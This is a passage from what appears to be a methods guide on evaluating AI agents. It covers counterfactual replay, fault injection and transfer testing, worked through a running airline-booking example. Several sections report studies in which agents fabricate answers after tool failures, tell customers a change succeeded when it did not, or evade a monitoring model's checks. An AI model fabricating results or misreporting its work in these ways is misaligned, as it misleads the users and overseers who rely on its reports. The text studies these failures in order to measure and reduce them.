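Rerunning the agent with the original step kept controls for luck, because an agent that failed once might still succeed half the time from the same position. Suppose the airline agent succeeds in 14 of 20 reruns with step 4 replaced and in 1 of 20 with it kept. The difference is 65 percentage points with a standard error of about 11, which is strong evidence that step 4 mattered.

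*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, June 2026) lets an evaluator change a run in five ways: redraw an action from the same model, force a particular action, alter a tool's result, edit the history, or switch to another model from that point on. Attribution relies on redrawing, because it gives the agent no new information. Shah estimates the failure rate after the redraw and compares it with the observed failure, with a confidence interval for the difference.

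Redrawing an early step also redraws everything after it. If the evaluator redraws step 1 of the airline run, the agent gets a new chance at step 4 and succeeds 70% of the time. Steps 1 to 4 therefore all appear equally responsible. Shah solves this by choosing the latest step where redrawing still makes a statistically clear difference, called the point of commitment.

The rule can select a different step depending on the number of reruns. Redrawing step 5 succeeds 5% of the time, because the agent occasionally rereads the search results and corrects itself. Twenty reruns would produce about one success, too few to be clear, so the rule would usually select step 4. Two hundred reruns would produce about ten, so the rule would select step 5, even though nearly all the loss occurred at step 4. Looking for the largest loss between successive restart points, as Shen and colleagues do, avoids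 this problem.

### Lucky repairs and helpful hints

Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, published in May 2026, search for steps that can be repaired. A language model sees a step, its context and feedback about the failure, and proposes three small corrections. The step's Causal Responsibility Score is

CRS(s_i) = 1 if at least one correction leads to success, and 0 otherwise

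When several corrections work, CausalFlow keeps the one that changes the fewest words. It found a repair for 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%), with rates ranging from 22% on difficult web-search questions to 52% on school mathematics. In the two web-browsing benchmarks, a language model predicted whether each corrected run would succeed, without re-executing it. Bonagiri and colleagues checked 30 repairs from each of these benchmarks by hand and found that about 91% held up in one and 86% in the other.

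Taking the best of three attempts makes it easy to mistake luck for a cause. An agent that continues from step 1 of the airline run succeeds 70% of the time, so even a useless correction to step 1 would score 1 with probability 1 − 0.3³, or 97%. Testing every step of a 20-step run takes 60 attempts. If these are independent and each has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one step scores 1 is 95%. A single success is a reason to rerun that correction many more times, with the original step as a control.

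The correction may also contain information that the agent lacked. If the evaluator replaces step 1 with a note that the customer needs flight 482, the run will succeed and step 1 will appear to have caused the failure. *AgenTracer* (2025) risks this by replacing actions with "oracle guidance". CausalFlow's repair prompt included the correct answer and an instruction not to use it directly. Removing the answer lowered performance on the difficult web-search questions by 21 points. The repair rate on those questions was only 21.9% in the main experiment, so if both figures measure the same thing, almost no repairs would have succeeded without the answer.

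One check is to insert the same hint at a step that nobody suspects. If this works equally well, the hint itself fixed the run, and the test gives little evidence about the suspected step. Another check is to replace the suspected step with text that contains no information. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, using conversations where the user reveals a request a little at a time. They replaced one of the model's turns with "Acknowledged" and then replayed the user's recorded messages.

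They tested 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than when it received the whole request at once. At least one replacement improved the result in 151 of them, and more than one did in 100 of those. This is further evidence that a failure need not be caused by a single step. But they compared each replacement with the original conversation, which they had selected because it went badly, so rerunning it unedited might also have improved some results. When they ran the tests for 60 of the largest effects three times each, only 43 effects were in the same direction every time, even at temperature 0.

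Replaying recorded messages also leaves out the user's reaction to a corrected step. If the airline agent had named the right flight in step 6, the customer would not have complained about the wrong one.

### Two errors that are each enough

Suppose the airline agent books the wrong flight and also forgets to refund the fare difference. Either error alone makes the final database wrong. If the evaluator repairs one and makes the agent repeat the other as recorded, the run still fails. Testing one step at a time would therefore identify neither error as a cause, even though repairing both makes the run succeed.

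The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, considers every order in which the evaluator could make the repairs. Each repair's share is the average amount it adds to the success rate over those orders. If the evaluator repairs the flight first, that adds 0 and the refund then adds 1. In the reverse order, the refund adds 0 and the flight adds 1. Each repair's share is therefore

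(0 + 1) / 2 = ½

Repairing one error alone achieves nothing, even though its share is one half. The shares are the same when repairing either error would be enough. Suppose the agent picks the wrong flight and forgets to ask the customer to confirm it, and either picking the right flight or asking for confirmation would have prevented the failure.

| | Wrong flight and missing refund | Wrong flight and missing confirmation |
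|---|---|---|
| Success with no repair | 0 | 0 |
| Success with the flight repaired | 0 | 1 |
| Success with the other error repaired | 0 | 1 |
| Success with both repaired | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley shares | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| Interaction | +1 | −1 |

In the first case the developer has to fix both errors, while in the second fixing either one is enough. The interaction distinguishes the two cases, so an evaluator should publish all four success rates along with the shares.

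Equal shares are also a poor guide to what to fix first. If the agent books the wrong flight in 20% of all runs and independently forgets the refund in 2%, it succeeds 78% of the time. Fixing the flight error would raise this to 98%, and fixing the refund error would raise it only to 80%.

The shares also don't measure blame, because they depend on how the evaluator divides the run into steps. If booking the wrong flight took two calls and both needed repair, there would be three necessary repairs with a third each. The flight error's total share would rise from one half to two-thirds, even though the model made the same mistake.

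This assumes that the evaluator keeps the second error in the reruns. If the agent continued freely after the first repair, it would probably remember the refund. The reruns would succeed, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that the flight error was the only cause of the original failure.

### Planted causes and real runs

Shah tested Causal Agent Replay on two small simulations with known causes. In the first, the middle of three steps decided the outcome, and the method identified it. In the second, as in the missing-confirmation case, the run failed only if two particular steps both went wrong. The published total implies that each of these steps went wrong 30% of the time when redrawn, so keeping both errors raised the failure rate from 0.3² = 0.09 to 1. Each step's correct share was half of that 0.91 increase, or 0.455. The method estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps, and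 about 0 for a third, irrelevant step.

These results show that the estimator calculates correctly when its assumptions hold. The simulations had a complete list of steps and a state that the program could restore perfectly, but a real run may lack either. Shah did not report testing cases where each error alone is enough to cause the failure. Planted errors can also be easier to find than natural ones. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, report a trained classifier that located 66% of planted errors and 20% of natural ones, although the two groups also contained different types of task.

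Pakhomov and Nijkamp object that Causal Agent Replay reports no measurement of how faithfully it restores a run. Their experiment shows how a restoration can go wrong unnoticed. They saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools fail at random, restored five copies of each, and let a fixed program, not a language model, continue the run. The five copies of each state always behaved identically, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

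The saved states omitted the position in the random number sequence that determined which tool calls failed. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original run. An evaluator who had only compared the copies with each other would have missed the problem. The program retried failed calls, so the final grades were the same throughout. The experiment therefore does not show how often such differences would change a conclusion about an agent.

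The history and the environment must also match. If the evaluator edits step 5 to read "flight 482" but leaves flight 428 in the database, the agent continues from a situation that could not have occurred. To test the effect of a different booking, the evaluator has to restore the database to its state before step 5 and then make the new booking.

### Costs and actions that cannot be undone

Testing each step of a 20-step run 20 times takes 400 reruns, not counting controls. Testing every pair of steps the same way would take another 3,800. Shen and colleagues saved effort by restarting eight times from every fifth step (every tenth after step 50), then repeatedly halving the intervals where the success rate fell by at least 0.25. They still needed an average of 331 reruns per failed run.

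Some runs cannot be replayed. Shen and colleagues could reproduce only 70 of 94 recorded runs exactly, because the others printed values that changed each time. Excluding such runs may favour simpler tasks. In their survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, Liu and Li (2026) point out that the text of a run is not enough to restore hidden state or an outside service that has since changed. Replaying a step that sends an email or a payment would also send it again. Shah replaces real tools that have side effects with simulated ones, so the conclusions depend on how closely the simulated tools resemble the real ones.

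An airline cannot ask customers to repeat past calls, but it can test a suspected cause of failure on new ones. For example, it could randomly select half of new calls and require the agent to reread the search results before booking. This would show whether the extra check reduces wrong bookings in general, but not whether it would have prevented the original failure.

### A procedure for a confounded failure

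When two or more causes could explain a failure, the evaluator can work through them in this order:

1. **Rule out setup faults.** Besides checking the machine, the task and the scorer, compare the call that the model wrote with the call that the tool received. According to human labels in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026), 56 of 102 failures arose on the path between the model and the tool. A language model that read the transcripts blamed the model for 97 of the 102, so it was wrong in at least 51 cases. Replaying whole steps can miss these faults too, because the change happens within a single call.

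2. **Reproduce the failure.** Run the task 20 times from the start. If the agent never succeeds, restarting from different steps will probably not show where it went wrong, and component tests are more useful. If it almost always succeeds, the failure was rare, and finding out how often it happens may matter more than explaining one example.

3. **Replay single changes.** A judge's reading of the transcript can supply the first suspects. *DoVer* (2025), a debugging method for multi-agent systems, treats such a reading as a hypothesis to test. Redraw each suspected step or replace it with neutral text, and compare the results with reruns that keep the original step. Then repeat the most successful change on fresh reruns.

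4. **Test pairs.** This is necessary if no single repair helps much, or if the record contains a second error that disappeared in the reruns. Force the agent to repeat the second error, and measure the success rate with neither error repaired, with each one repaired, and with both repaired. With five suspects there are ten pairs, and 20 reruns of each double repair take 200 reruns in total. If only the double repair works, the developer has to fix both errors. If either repair works alone, the developer can choose the cheaper one.

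## Injecting faults to test detection and recovery

Counterfactual replay removes a suspected error from a failed run, whereas fault injection adds a known error to a run to see how the agent responds. The evaluator therefore knows what went wrong first, and doesn't have to wait for rare problems to occur. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), which tests faults in the messages between agents, notes that many are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to wait for in a live system.

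### Describing a fault

"The booking tool fails" is too vague for another evaluator to reproduce. A full description has five parts:

| Property | Question | Airline example |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Where does the error enter? | The booking tool's reply |
| Type | What is wrong? | The tool reports success without changing the booking |
| Timing | Which call triggers it? | The first attempt to change the booking |
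| Persistence | Does trying again help? | No, every later attempt fails the same way |
| Visibility | Does the reply show that something is wrong? | No |

*ToolMisuseBench* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) specifies these choices in each task. A fault can start at a particular tool, at the nth call, when an argument matches a pattern, or at random from a fixed seed, so evaluators can repeat the same fault for every agent.

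The effect of a fault's type can be confused with the effect of its timing. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) typically injected timeouts and corrupted values at the second step, but missing tools and changed data formats at the fifth, because it could inject those two only once the agent called a particular tool. If agents coped worse with missing tools than with timeouts, the later timing could be the reason.

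The right response to a fault depends on how persistent it is. A transient fault goes away after one call, a permanent one stays until somebody repairs the tool, and an intermittent one comes and goes. Retrying makes sense after a transient timeout but is useless if the agent lacks permission to open a file.

A timeout is easier for an agent to notice than a false success message. After a timeout, the agent has an error message and no data, so it knows that something went wrong. A false success message is identical to the one it would receive if the booking had changed, so it can discover the fault only by checking something else, such as the booking record.

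### Ordinary faults and attacks

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* tests only common production problems, such as outages and wrong settings, and excludes intelligent attackers. Ordinary faults and attacks need separate results even if they produce the same bad reply. For ordinary faults, the evaluator wants the average result over the problems users are likely to meet, but an attacker picks the fault that does the most damage and can keep trying.

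*AgentCheck* (2026) tested five agents on three families of faults. On average, they passed about 92% of the tests with failed tool calls, 48% of those with bad data and 92% of those with security faults. A 92% pass rate is fairly reassuring for failed tool calls but not for security faults, because if each attack had an independent 8% chance of working, an attacker who tried ten would succeed at least once about 57% of the time.

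### Four ways to respond well

Suppose the booking tool reports success but leaves the customer on the morning flight. The evaluator can measure four things:

- **Noticing:** the agent rereads the booking and recognises that it has not changed.
- **Avoiding reliance:** the agent does not tell the customer that the change went through, or take any other step that assumes it did.
- **Recovering:** the agent gets the booking changed, by trying again or by another route.
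- **Reporting honestly:** if the agent cannot change the booking, it tells the customer so.

An agent can detect a fault, recover from it or report it honestly without doing all three. One that submits every change twice may recover from a transient fault without noticing it. Another may see that the booking hasn't changed and still tell the customer that it has. An agent that reports the fault honestly but never recovers has failed the task, though the airline's staff can then make the change themselves.

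A higher recovery rate also does not always mean more completed tasks. Sigdel and Baral tested scripted programs, not language models. When tools timed out, by the benchmark's measure, the simplest script never recovered and one that repaired its own calls recovered half the time, but both completed about half of the tasks.

*Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) isolates honest reporting by giving every model the same failed tool result before it writes anything. This is a component test of the final report, since no model can avoid the failure by choosing another tool. The 100 tasks include versions in which the user pressures the agent.

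### The same task with and without the fault

An agent may fail a faulted run for reasons unrelated to the fault. The evaluator therefore also runs the task clean, with the same model, harness and starting state, and calculates

effect of the fault = P(failure with the fault) − P(failure without it)

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) used this design to measure the damage from one wrong argument in a tool call. The agents answered questions and made bookings with simulated weather, calendar and medical tools. After the model wrote its first tool call, software replaced one argument with a valid but wrong value, such as Manchester for London or another patient's number. The agent then received the result of the altered call.

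Over 1,085 pairs of runs with seven models, the error rate rose from 52.4% in the clean runs to 74.5% in the faulted runs, an increase of 22.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 18.4 to 25.5). Without the clean runs, an evaluator might have attributed the whole 74.5% to the fault. Only the faulted run was wrong in 286 pairs, and only the clean run was wrong in 47. Results also vary by chance, as those 47 pairs show, and each version ran only once.

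Two models' results hardly changed under the fault, but this does not by itself show robustness. Gemini 2.0 Flash got about 95% of tasks wrong with or without the fault. It executed no tools in 165 of its 175 faulted runs, so there was rarely a call to corrupt. It usually wrote a tool call and a final answer together, and the harness accepted the answer without making the call. An earlier version of the paper reported that the model rejected 95% of the injected errors, but Gurram has since withdrawn that interpretation.

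In the 376 pairs where the faulted run made at least one tool call and all its calls were valid, the error rate rose by 44.7 points, from 26.3% to 71.0%. This increase is closer to the damage when a wrong argument gets through, but it is a less secure causal estimate because the selection of pairs depended on the agent's behaviour in the faulted run.

The size of the effect also depended on the scorer. Gurram's main scorer checked the executed calls and compared the values in the answer with the correct tool results. On the same pairs, the effect was 2.5 points when scored by a panel of three language-model judges and −3.2 points when scored by a simple text match. The reference texts described the task but did not contain the answer, so a report of the weather in the wrong city could still match one. Most of the models were older, and the harness did not show them the tools' parameter names.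 Another harness might give quite different figures.

### Counting runs in which the fault never happened

Injected faults often fail to take effect, and Gemini's case is an extreme example. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, missing tools took effect in only 71% of the runs meant to have them, and changed formats in only 74%, because some agents never called the affected tool.

The opposite problem arises when every call has its own chance of a fault, as in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026). If each call fails with probability λ, an agent that makes n calls meets at least one fault with probability

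1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ

If each call independently has a fault with probability λ = 0.2, the chance of at least one fault is 49% over three calls and 83% over eight. A careful agent that makes extra calls to check its work will therefore meet more faults than a careless one.

Analysing every run measures how an unreliable tool affects the agent's results. Excluding runs without a fault comes closer to measuring the effect of encountering one, but the agent's own behaviour then affects which runs are included. An evaluator should report both results, along with the number of faults per run.

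### How much common faults lower scores

Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o on 20 short tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. For Gemini, success fell from 96.9% on the original tasks to 84.0% when Gupta both reworded the instructions and injected faults. In a separate experiment, the agents met one type of fault at a time or a mixture. With 80 runs in each condition, the success rates were as follows:

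| Faults | Success |
|---|---|
| Timeouts only | 98.75% |
| Partial responses only | 97.50% |
| Mixture | 96.25% |
| Rate limits only | 93.75% |

Gupta concludes that rate limits, which refuse calls made too often, do the most damage, and suggests that a mixture of fault types may help agents adapt. The evidence for both claims is thin. The results for the mixture and for rate limits differ by two runs out of 80. The mixture also had fewer rate limits, since it divided a similar total number of faults among several types, and this alone could explain why its score fell in the middle.

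Gupta also compared two harness designs. A plain loop recovered from 38 of 47 faults, and a loop with an added self-criticism step recovered from 35 of 52. The 14-point gap has a standard error of about 9 points, so it could well be due to chance.

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* found much larger losses. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The experiment tested two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, each with three harnesses. The average score for task completion was 8.08 out of 10 with the relay that changes nothing, and 3.23 with faults. The agents still finished between 88% and 97% of their runs, compared with 95% to 100% without faults, so counting unfinished runs would have missed most of the loss.

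The larger model did not keep a larger share of its score (estimated difference −0.009, confidence interval −0.39 to 0.37), but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out that size helps.

The LangChain harness lost the least, but it also met only 2.3 faults per run, against 8.6 for the harness that lost the most. Its advantage may come from handling errors better or from making fewer calls. In one LangChain run, the model did every unit conversion from memory, and the judge gave it 9.8 for fulfilling the task and 1.2 for its use of tools. Working from memory may be fine for simple conversions, but the airline agent has to look up a customer's booking.

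### Confident answers from incomplete data

An agent that cannot get the data it needs may invent an answer. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) measured how often this happens under nine types of fault. The agents worked with real files, databases and a local web server on 30 tasks, each with an alternative route to the answer. The four models were Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

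Across 2,100 faulted runs, the agents gave a correct answer in 45.6%, reported a failure or gave no result in 37.1%, and stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 17.3%. Kaynar and colleagues call the last group fabrication. Its rate ranged from 5.5% of runs for DeepSeek to 25.9% for the smaller Llama. These fabrication rates include wrong answers that the agents might have given even without a fault.

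The type of fault made a large difference:

| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data returned as if complete | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

In one run, a tool returned only half of the rows in a sales file, and the agent reported their sum, $32,000, as the total. The correct total was $48,750. The agent added correctly but did not notice that rows were missing.

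The faults in the table affected different tools on different tasks, so Kaynar and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison that changed only the tool's reply and kept the task, tool and timing of the fault the same. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs after a misleading partial result, 19.8% after an empty one and 16.0% after a message that the data was unavailable. This is stronger evidence that plausible content misleads agents. The gap was small for the smaller Llama (37% against 33%) and large for DeepSeek (25% against 0%).

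Telling the agent to be honest helps only if it knows something is wrong. Adding an instruction never to invent a value lowered fabrication from 15% to 6% after permission errors, but left it at about 40% when the tool returned partial data. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports that one added sentence cut dishonest answers roughly tenfold. That sentence named a failure state the agent could report, which may explain part of the larger benefit. Both studies found that agents are far more honest when the tool's reply signals the failure.

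A second model that monitored the agent reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% overall, but only from 38.3% to 32.1% when the agent received partial data. Monitoring began after an error appeared, and a shortened file produces no error. The monitor also checked that the figures in the answer came from the tool results, but this couldn't catch the $32,000 total because the agent had calculated it from real rows.

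### Did the agent see the evidence?

An agent that repeats a falsehood may have ignored evidence against it or may never have seen any. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, October 2026) distinguishes these two cases. It injects four kinds of false information into τ-bench's airline and retail tasks and records 1,191 faulted runs by five models.

Their main airline test resembles the false success message described above. The agent asks to change a reservation, and the tool replies that the change succeeded but leaves the reservation as it was. The agent could discover this by reading the reservation again. He and colleagues mark two moments in each run:

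- T_E is the step at which valid evidence against the falsehood has appeared in the agent's conversation.
- T_S is the agent's first message or action that depends on the fact in question, such as telling the customer that the flight has changed.

The agent had the evidence in time only if T_E comes before T_S. Valid evidence must come from a source that the fault did not affect and that is at least as authoritative as the false message. It must also concern the same reservation and request and, given what the agent knows, be enough to contradict the false message. An old copy of the reservation would not count, because it only describes the reservation before the attempted change.

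He and colleagues included a case only if they could demonstrate a permitted sequence of steps that would reveal the contradiction in time. The agent could therefore have seen the evidence in every included case, though it may not have done so in a given run.

In 101 of 141 runs, the agent adopted the falsehood, which means that it treated the change as real. An evaluator might conclude that agents ignore contrary evidence 72% of the time. But only 17 of the 101 had seen the contradiction first. Another 27 saw it later, and 57 never saw it. The published percentages for each model convert to these counts, for all 141 runs:

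| Model | Saw the contradiction before relying on the fact | Saw it later | Never saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 25 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2 | 20 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 | 6 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 | 0 | 30 |

In 57 runs, agents therefore saw the evidence in time, and they adopted the falsehood in 17 of these (30%). In the other 84, they had seen nothing that contradicted the tool, and they always adopted the falsehood.

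Even the 30% combines very different rates for different models. Luna adopted the falsehood in one of its 29 runs, and DeepSeek Flash in 13 or 14 of the 25 runs in which it had seen the contradiction. The other three models had three such runs in total, far too few to show how they respond to contrary evidence.

Terra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro both accepted the false information every time, but for different reasons. Terra usually reread the reservation after telling the customer that the change had gone through, so a developer could try making it check before replying. DeepSeek-V4-Pro never saw the unchanged reservation, so it would have to start checking the reservation.

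An airline would count all 101 runs as failures, because each one misinformed a customer or led to some other step based on a change that never happened. The 72% measures how often this fault gets through, not how often agents disregard what they have read.

Agents can also fail to notice evidence they have been shown. In another test, the tool changed the date of a return flight so that it conflicted with the outbound flight in the same reply. The agent had this evidence from the start in all 149 runs but adopted the wrong date every time. When the false detail was the payment type, agents adopted it in 89 of 150 runs.

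### A small cue to check again

Whether agents saw the evidence depended partly on the surrounding wording. He et al. repeated 115 runs of the suppressed-update test with four of the models after removing a cue that encouraged agents to reread the reservation.

| | With the cue | Without the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Reread the reservation | 61 | 18 |
| Saw the contradiction before relying on the change | 54 | 0 |
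| Adopted the falsehood | 76 | 115 |

Much of the apparent resistance to the fault therefore came from the interface. Changing one cue could make the same models look fairly resistant or not resistant at all, so evaluators should test the wording that the deployed agent will see.

The agent's final position on a claim can differ from its initial one. When the contradiction arrived late, the agent no longer endorsed the false claim at the end of 26 of 27 runs. When it arrived in time, the agent still endorsed the claim at the end of 14 of 17 runs. He et al. recommend reporting three results separately: preventing the error, revising it later, and repairing its consequences. For example, an agent may revise its claim and apologise to a customer for the wrong information, but leave the customer booked on the morning flight.

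Sorting runs this way requires finding the step at which the agent first relied on the falsehood. Human reviewers agreed closely, while automated judges did much worse. One of the best, an adapted version of the diagnostic tool AgentRx, found 82% of the runs in which the agent adopted the falsehood, but identified the exact step in only 45 of 88. It also wrongly flagged 16 of 30 runs in which the agent encountered the fault but did not rely on it. Its verdicts seem to have depended as much on the presence of the fault as on the agent's behaviour.

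The judge found at least 90% of adoptions when the contradiction appeared in the run, but only 9% when it didn't. It would therefore miss most of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's failures and could make the model that never checked look safest.

### When only clean successes qualify

SSCBench tested each model with faults only on tasks it had already solved without them. This removes one confound, because a model that can't change a booking at all would otherwise fail for reasons unrelated to the fault. But different models solve different tasks, so they aren't all tested with faults on the same ones.

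Suppose an airline compares two agents, A and B, on 50 easy and 50 hard bookings. Both handle faults equally well on the easy bookings, but only B can do the hard ones.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Bookings solved without the fault | 50 easy | 50 easy and 50 hard |
| Success with the fault on easy bookings | 90% | 90% |
| Success with the fault on hard bookings | Not tested | 40% |
| Score on all bookings that passed the gate | 90% | 65% |
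| Score on bookings that both solved | 90% | 90% |

The gate makes B look less robust because B qualified for harder tests. Comparing the agents only on bookings that both solved removes this bias.

In SSCBench, most of the task sets were nearly the same across models. On the suppressed-update test, the five models qualified for between 26 and 30 of the 30 cases. On a retail test with false product options, they qualified for only 18 to 22, so two models could have had as few as six cases in common. He et al. repeated their analysis of evidence timing using only the cases that all the models had solved, and the differences between models remained.

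The weakest agent largely determines which tasks remain in the shared set, so adding another weak agent could change the results for all the others. The remaining tasks are usually the easier ones, so the shared set doesn't measure how B handles faults on hard bookings, which an airline choosing B would want to know. The evaluator should therefore also report B's results on B's full set, without comparing them directly with A's.

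When the outcome is task success, chance can also make a fault look harmful. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of completing any booking, with or without the fault. If it retries the bookings it completed once without the fault, it will fail 40% of them, and the fault will seem to lower the success rate by 40 points. In Gurram's study, 286 of the 516 tasks (55%) that agents solved without the fault went wrong with it. Some of these would probably have gone wrong in a second run without the fault, since two identical runs of GPT-4o-mini received different grades on about 15% of tasks, even at temperature 0.

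The evaluator can correct for this by running the clean task again after the gate and comparing the faulted runs with these new clean runs instead of the qualifying runs. SSCBench is less exposed to the problem because it measures whether the agent relied on a particular planted falsehood, not whether it completed the task.

### How closely injected faults resemble real ones

Injecting faults can show how an agent handles them, but predicting failures in use also requires knowing how often each fault occurs. At the rates Kaynar and colleagues report, agents would fabricate in about 18% of faulted runs if 90% of an airline's faults were permission errors and 10% were partial results, and in about 36% if those proportions were reversed.

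Unusually, *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* takes its mixture of faults from real reports. It draws on 57,240 discussions of software problems and changes from 1,774 public tool projects, and a language model sorted the failures by type and persistence. In the resulting mixture, 91.3% of faults were permanent and 71.2% were explicit errors.

Programmers are more likely to report a fault that keeps happening than one that disappears on the next try. The researchers therefore describe the mixture as a stress test, not an estimate of how often tools fail. Only 9 of the 1,905 faults that occurred in their experiment were transient or intermittent, too few to show how agents handle them. The researchers imitated wrong output by replacing words or characters at random, and did not cut results short. This may be a serious omission, because partial results caused the most fabrication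 in the experiments by Kaynar and colleagues.

Real silent faults can be harder to recover from than injected ones. *SilentProbe* (2026) tested agents on commercial services. In one case, agents searched for people working in "information security" and got no results, because the service lists them under "it". Agents tried another search term in only 11 of the 94 runs that ended with an empty result, and they never found the data. They gave a false negative, such as saying that no such people exist, in 41% of cases and made up a figure in 12%. Every task by Kaynar and colleagues can be solved another way, which makes recovery measurable but may make it look easier than it is in practice.

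A fault may also lie in the interaction between components. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of a collection of scientific tools, argues that a silent failure is a property of the whole chain of agent, connecting software, service and tool. Changing the tool's reply imitates only some of these failures. An evaluator can make the injected faults more realistic by replaying faults from the deployed system's logs, though silent faults may not have been logged.

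### Several faults at once

Even accurate results for individual faults may not predict what happens when several occur together, because one fault can remove the agent's protection against another. Another experiment in SSCBench comes close to showing this. When the only fault was a false success message, two DeepSeek models adopted the falsehood in 47 of 56 runs. When He and colleagues also changed the reservation record to match the message, the models adopted it in all 56.

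The second fault would do no harm alone, because a record showing the new flight would be correct if the booking really had changed. Testing each fault separately would show that only the first is harmful, and would miss that the second disables the only check against it.

Faults can also use up the same resources. An agent that spends most of its allowed steps retrying a slow search may have too few left to reread the booking. The joint effect can also be smaller than expected. A visible error may make the agent more careful, so that it then finds a silent one, or the first fault may end the run before the second can occur.

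Gupta's mixture of faults does not measure these effects. It varied the type of fault from call to call, and many runs probably had at most one fault. To measure how two faults interact, the evaluator needs runs with neither fault, with each fault alone, and with both.

Nine types of fault make 36 pairs, so testing every pair three times on 30 tasks would take 3,240 runs per agent, about six times as many as Kaynar and colleagues used for single faults. An evaluator can start with pairs in which one fault blocks the way the agent detects or recovers from the other. For the airline agent, that means combining a false success message with a booking lookup that is out of date or unavailable.

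## Testing whether performance transfers to new settings

An agent can recover from every injected fault and still depend on the tools and rules of the one airline it was developed for. A transfer test measures how much of its performance carries over to a new setting. The result is hard to interpret unless the evaluator states what changed, because a "new setting" could mean one renamed tool or a different industry, and an agent that handles the renamed tool may fail in the new industry.

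### What changed, and how far

*From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo et al., 2026) separates the environment from the task. The environment consists of the possible states, the available actions and the function P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that action a turns state s into state s′. For the airline agent, handling a refund request is a new task in an old environment, while changing a flight in another carrier's booking system is an old task in a new environment.

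Psychologists had a similar problem with human learning. In *When and Where Do We Apply What We Learn?* (2002), Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci argued that researchers disagreed about how well people transfer skills partly because they had no common definition of the distance between the original task and the new one. Their taxonomy has nine dimensions. Three concern the content: whether the skill is a specific procedure or a general principle, whether the test measures speed, accuracy or approach, and whether people must recognise for themselves that the skill applies. The other six concern the context, which can differ in subject, place, time, purpose, social setting and medium. Transfer is near when the differences are small and far when they are large. A test can be near on one dimension and far on another. For example, an airline's AI agent that moves from text chat to phone calls faces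 a new medium but the same subject.

For the airline agent, an evaluator could start with the original test and make one of these changes at a time:

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Wording | The customer writes "I can't make the morning one" and never mentions a change |
| Data | New customers, flights and cities |
| Tool names | The booking tool has a new name but works the same way |
| Interface | The agent clicks through a web page instead of calling tools |
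| Rules | Another carrier allows two changes and charges for the second |
| Task structure | Every passenger in a group must agree before the agent changes anything |
| Domain | Hotel reservations |
| Users | Customers give facts out of order or change their minds |
| Stakes | Real bookings and real money |

The changes in the lower rows are harder to isolate. Switching to hotel reservations introduces both new data and new rules, and changing the task structure also tests new combinations of familiar steps.

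The evaluator then makes several changes together, because a new carrier has its own tool names and rules. Suppose new names lower the agent's score by 3 points, new rules lower it by 6, and both together lower it by 20. The extra 11 points come from an interaction between the two changes. Perhaps the agent coped with unfamiliar names by relying on rules it knew, and could no longer do so when the rules changed too. An evaluator short of time can start with the new carrier's whole system. If the score falls, restoring the original features one at a time helps locate the cause.

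### When the new tasks are also harder

A lower score in a new setting may mean only that the new tasks are harder. Suppose the airline agent completes 80% of bookings for the original carrier and 50% for a new one. The evaluator gives the same two sets of bookings to a reference group of human booking staff, who complete 90% and 85%. Subtracting the staff's drop from the agent's drop leaves

(80 − 50) − (90 − 85) = 25 points

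The 25 points estimate how much the agent lost because the setting was new to it. That reading needs several assumptions:

- The extra difficulty costs the agent as many points as it costs the staff. This is doubtful when they start from different levels. The staff's failure rate rose by half, from 10% to 15%. If difficulty also raised the agent's failure rate by half, the agent would fall to 70%, leaving 20 points unexplained. Assuming an equal proportional change in the odds of success leaves about 22.
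- The staff are equally familiar with both carriers. If they work for the original one, some of their 5-point drop comes from unfamiliar rules, and the subtraction removes too much.
- The same features make a booking hard for people and for the agent. A policy that exists only as a scanned image might slow the staff very little and defeat the agent.
- The staff's own ability stays the same. If they handle the new carrier's bookings second, practice may hide some of the difficulty.

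Sampling error adds to the doubt. Each of the four percentages is based on 100 separate bookings, so the 25-point estimate has a standard error of about 8 points and a 95% confidence interval of about 9 to 41 points.

The correction also doesn't account for unknown training data. If the original bookings were in the model's training data, some of the 80% came from memory, and the drop overstates the agent's trouble with new rules. If the new carrier's policy was in the data, the setting was not new to the model, and the drop understates that trouble. The developer of the harness usually cannot check, because only the company that trained the model knows what data it used. Even if the evaluator writes private tasks, the model may have practised on thousands of similar ones.

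### Training in one environment and testing in others

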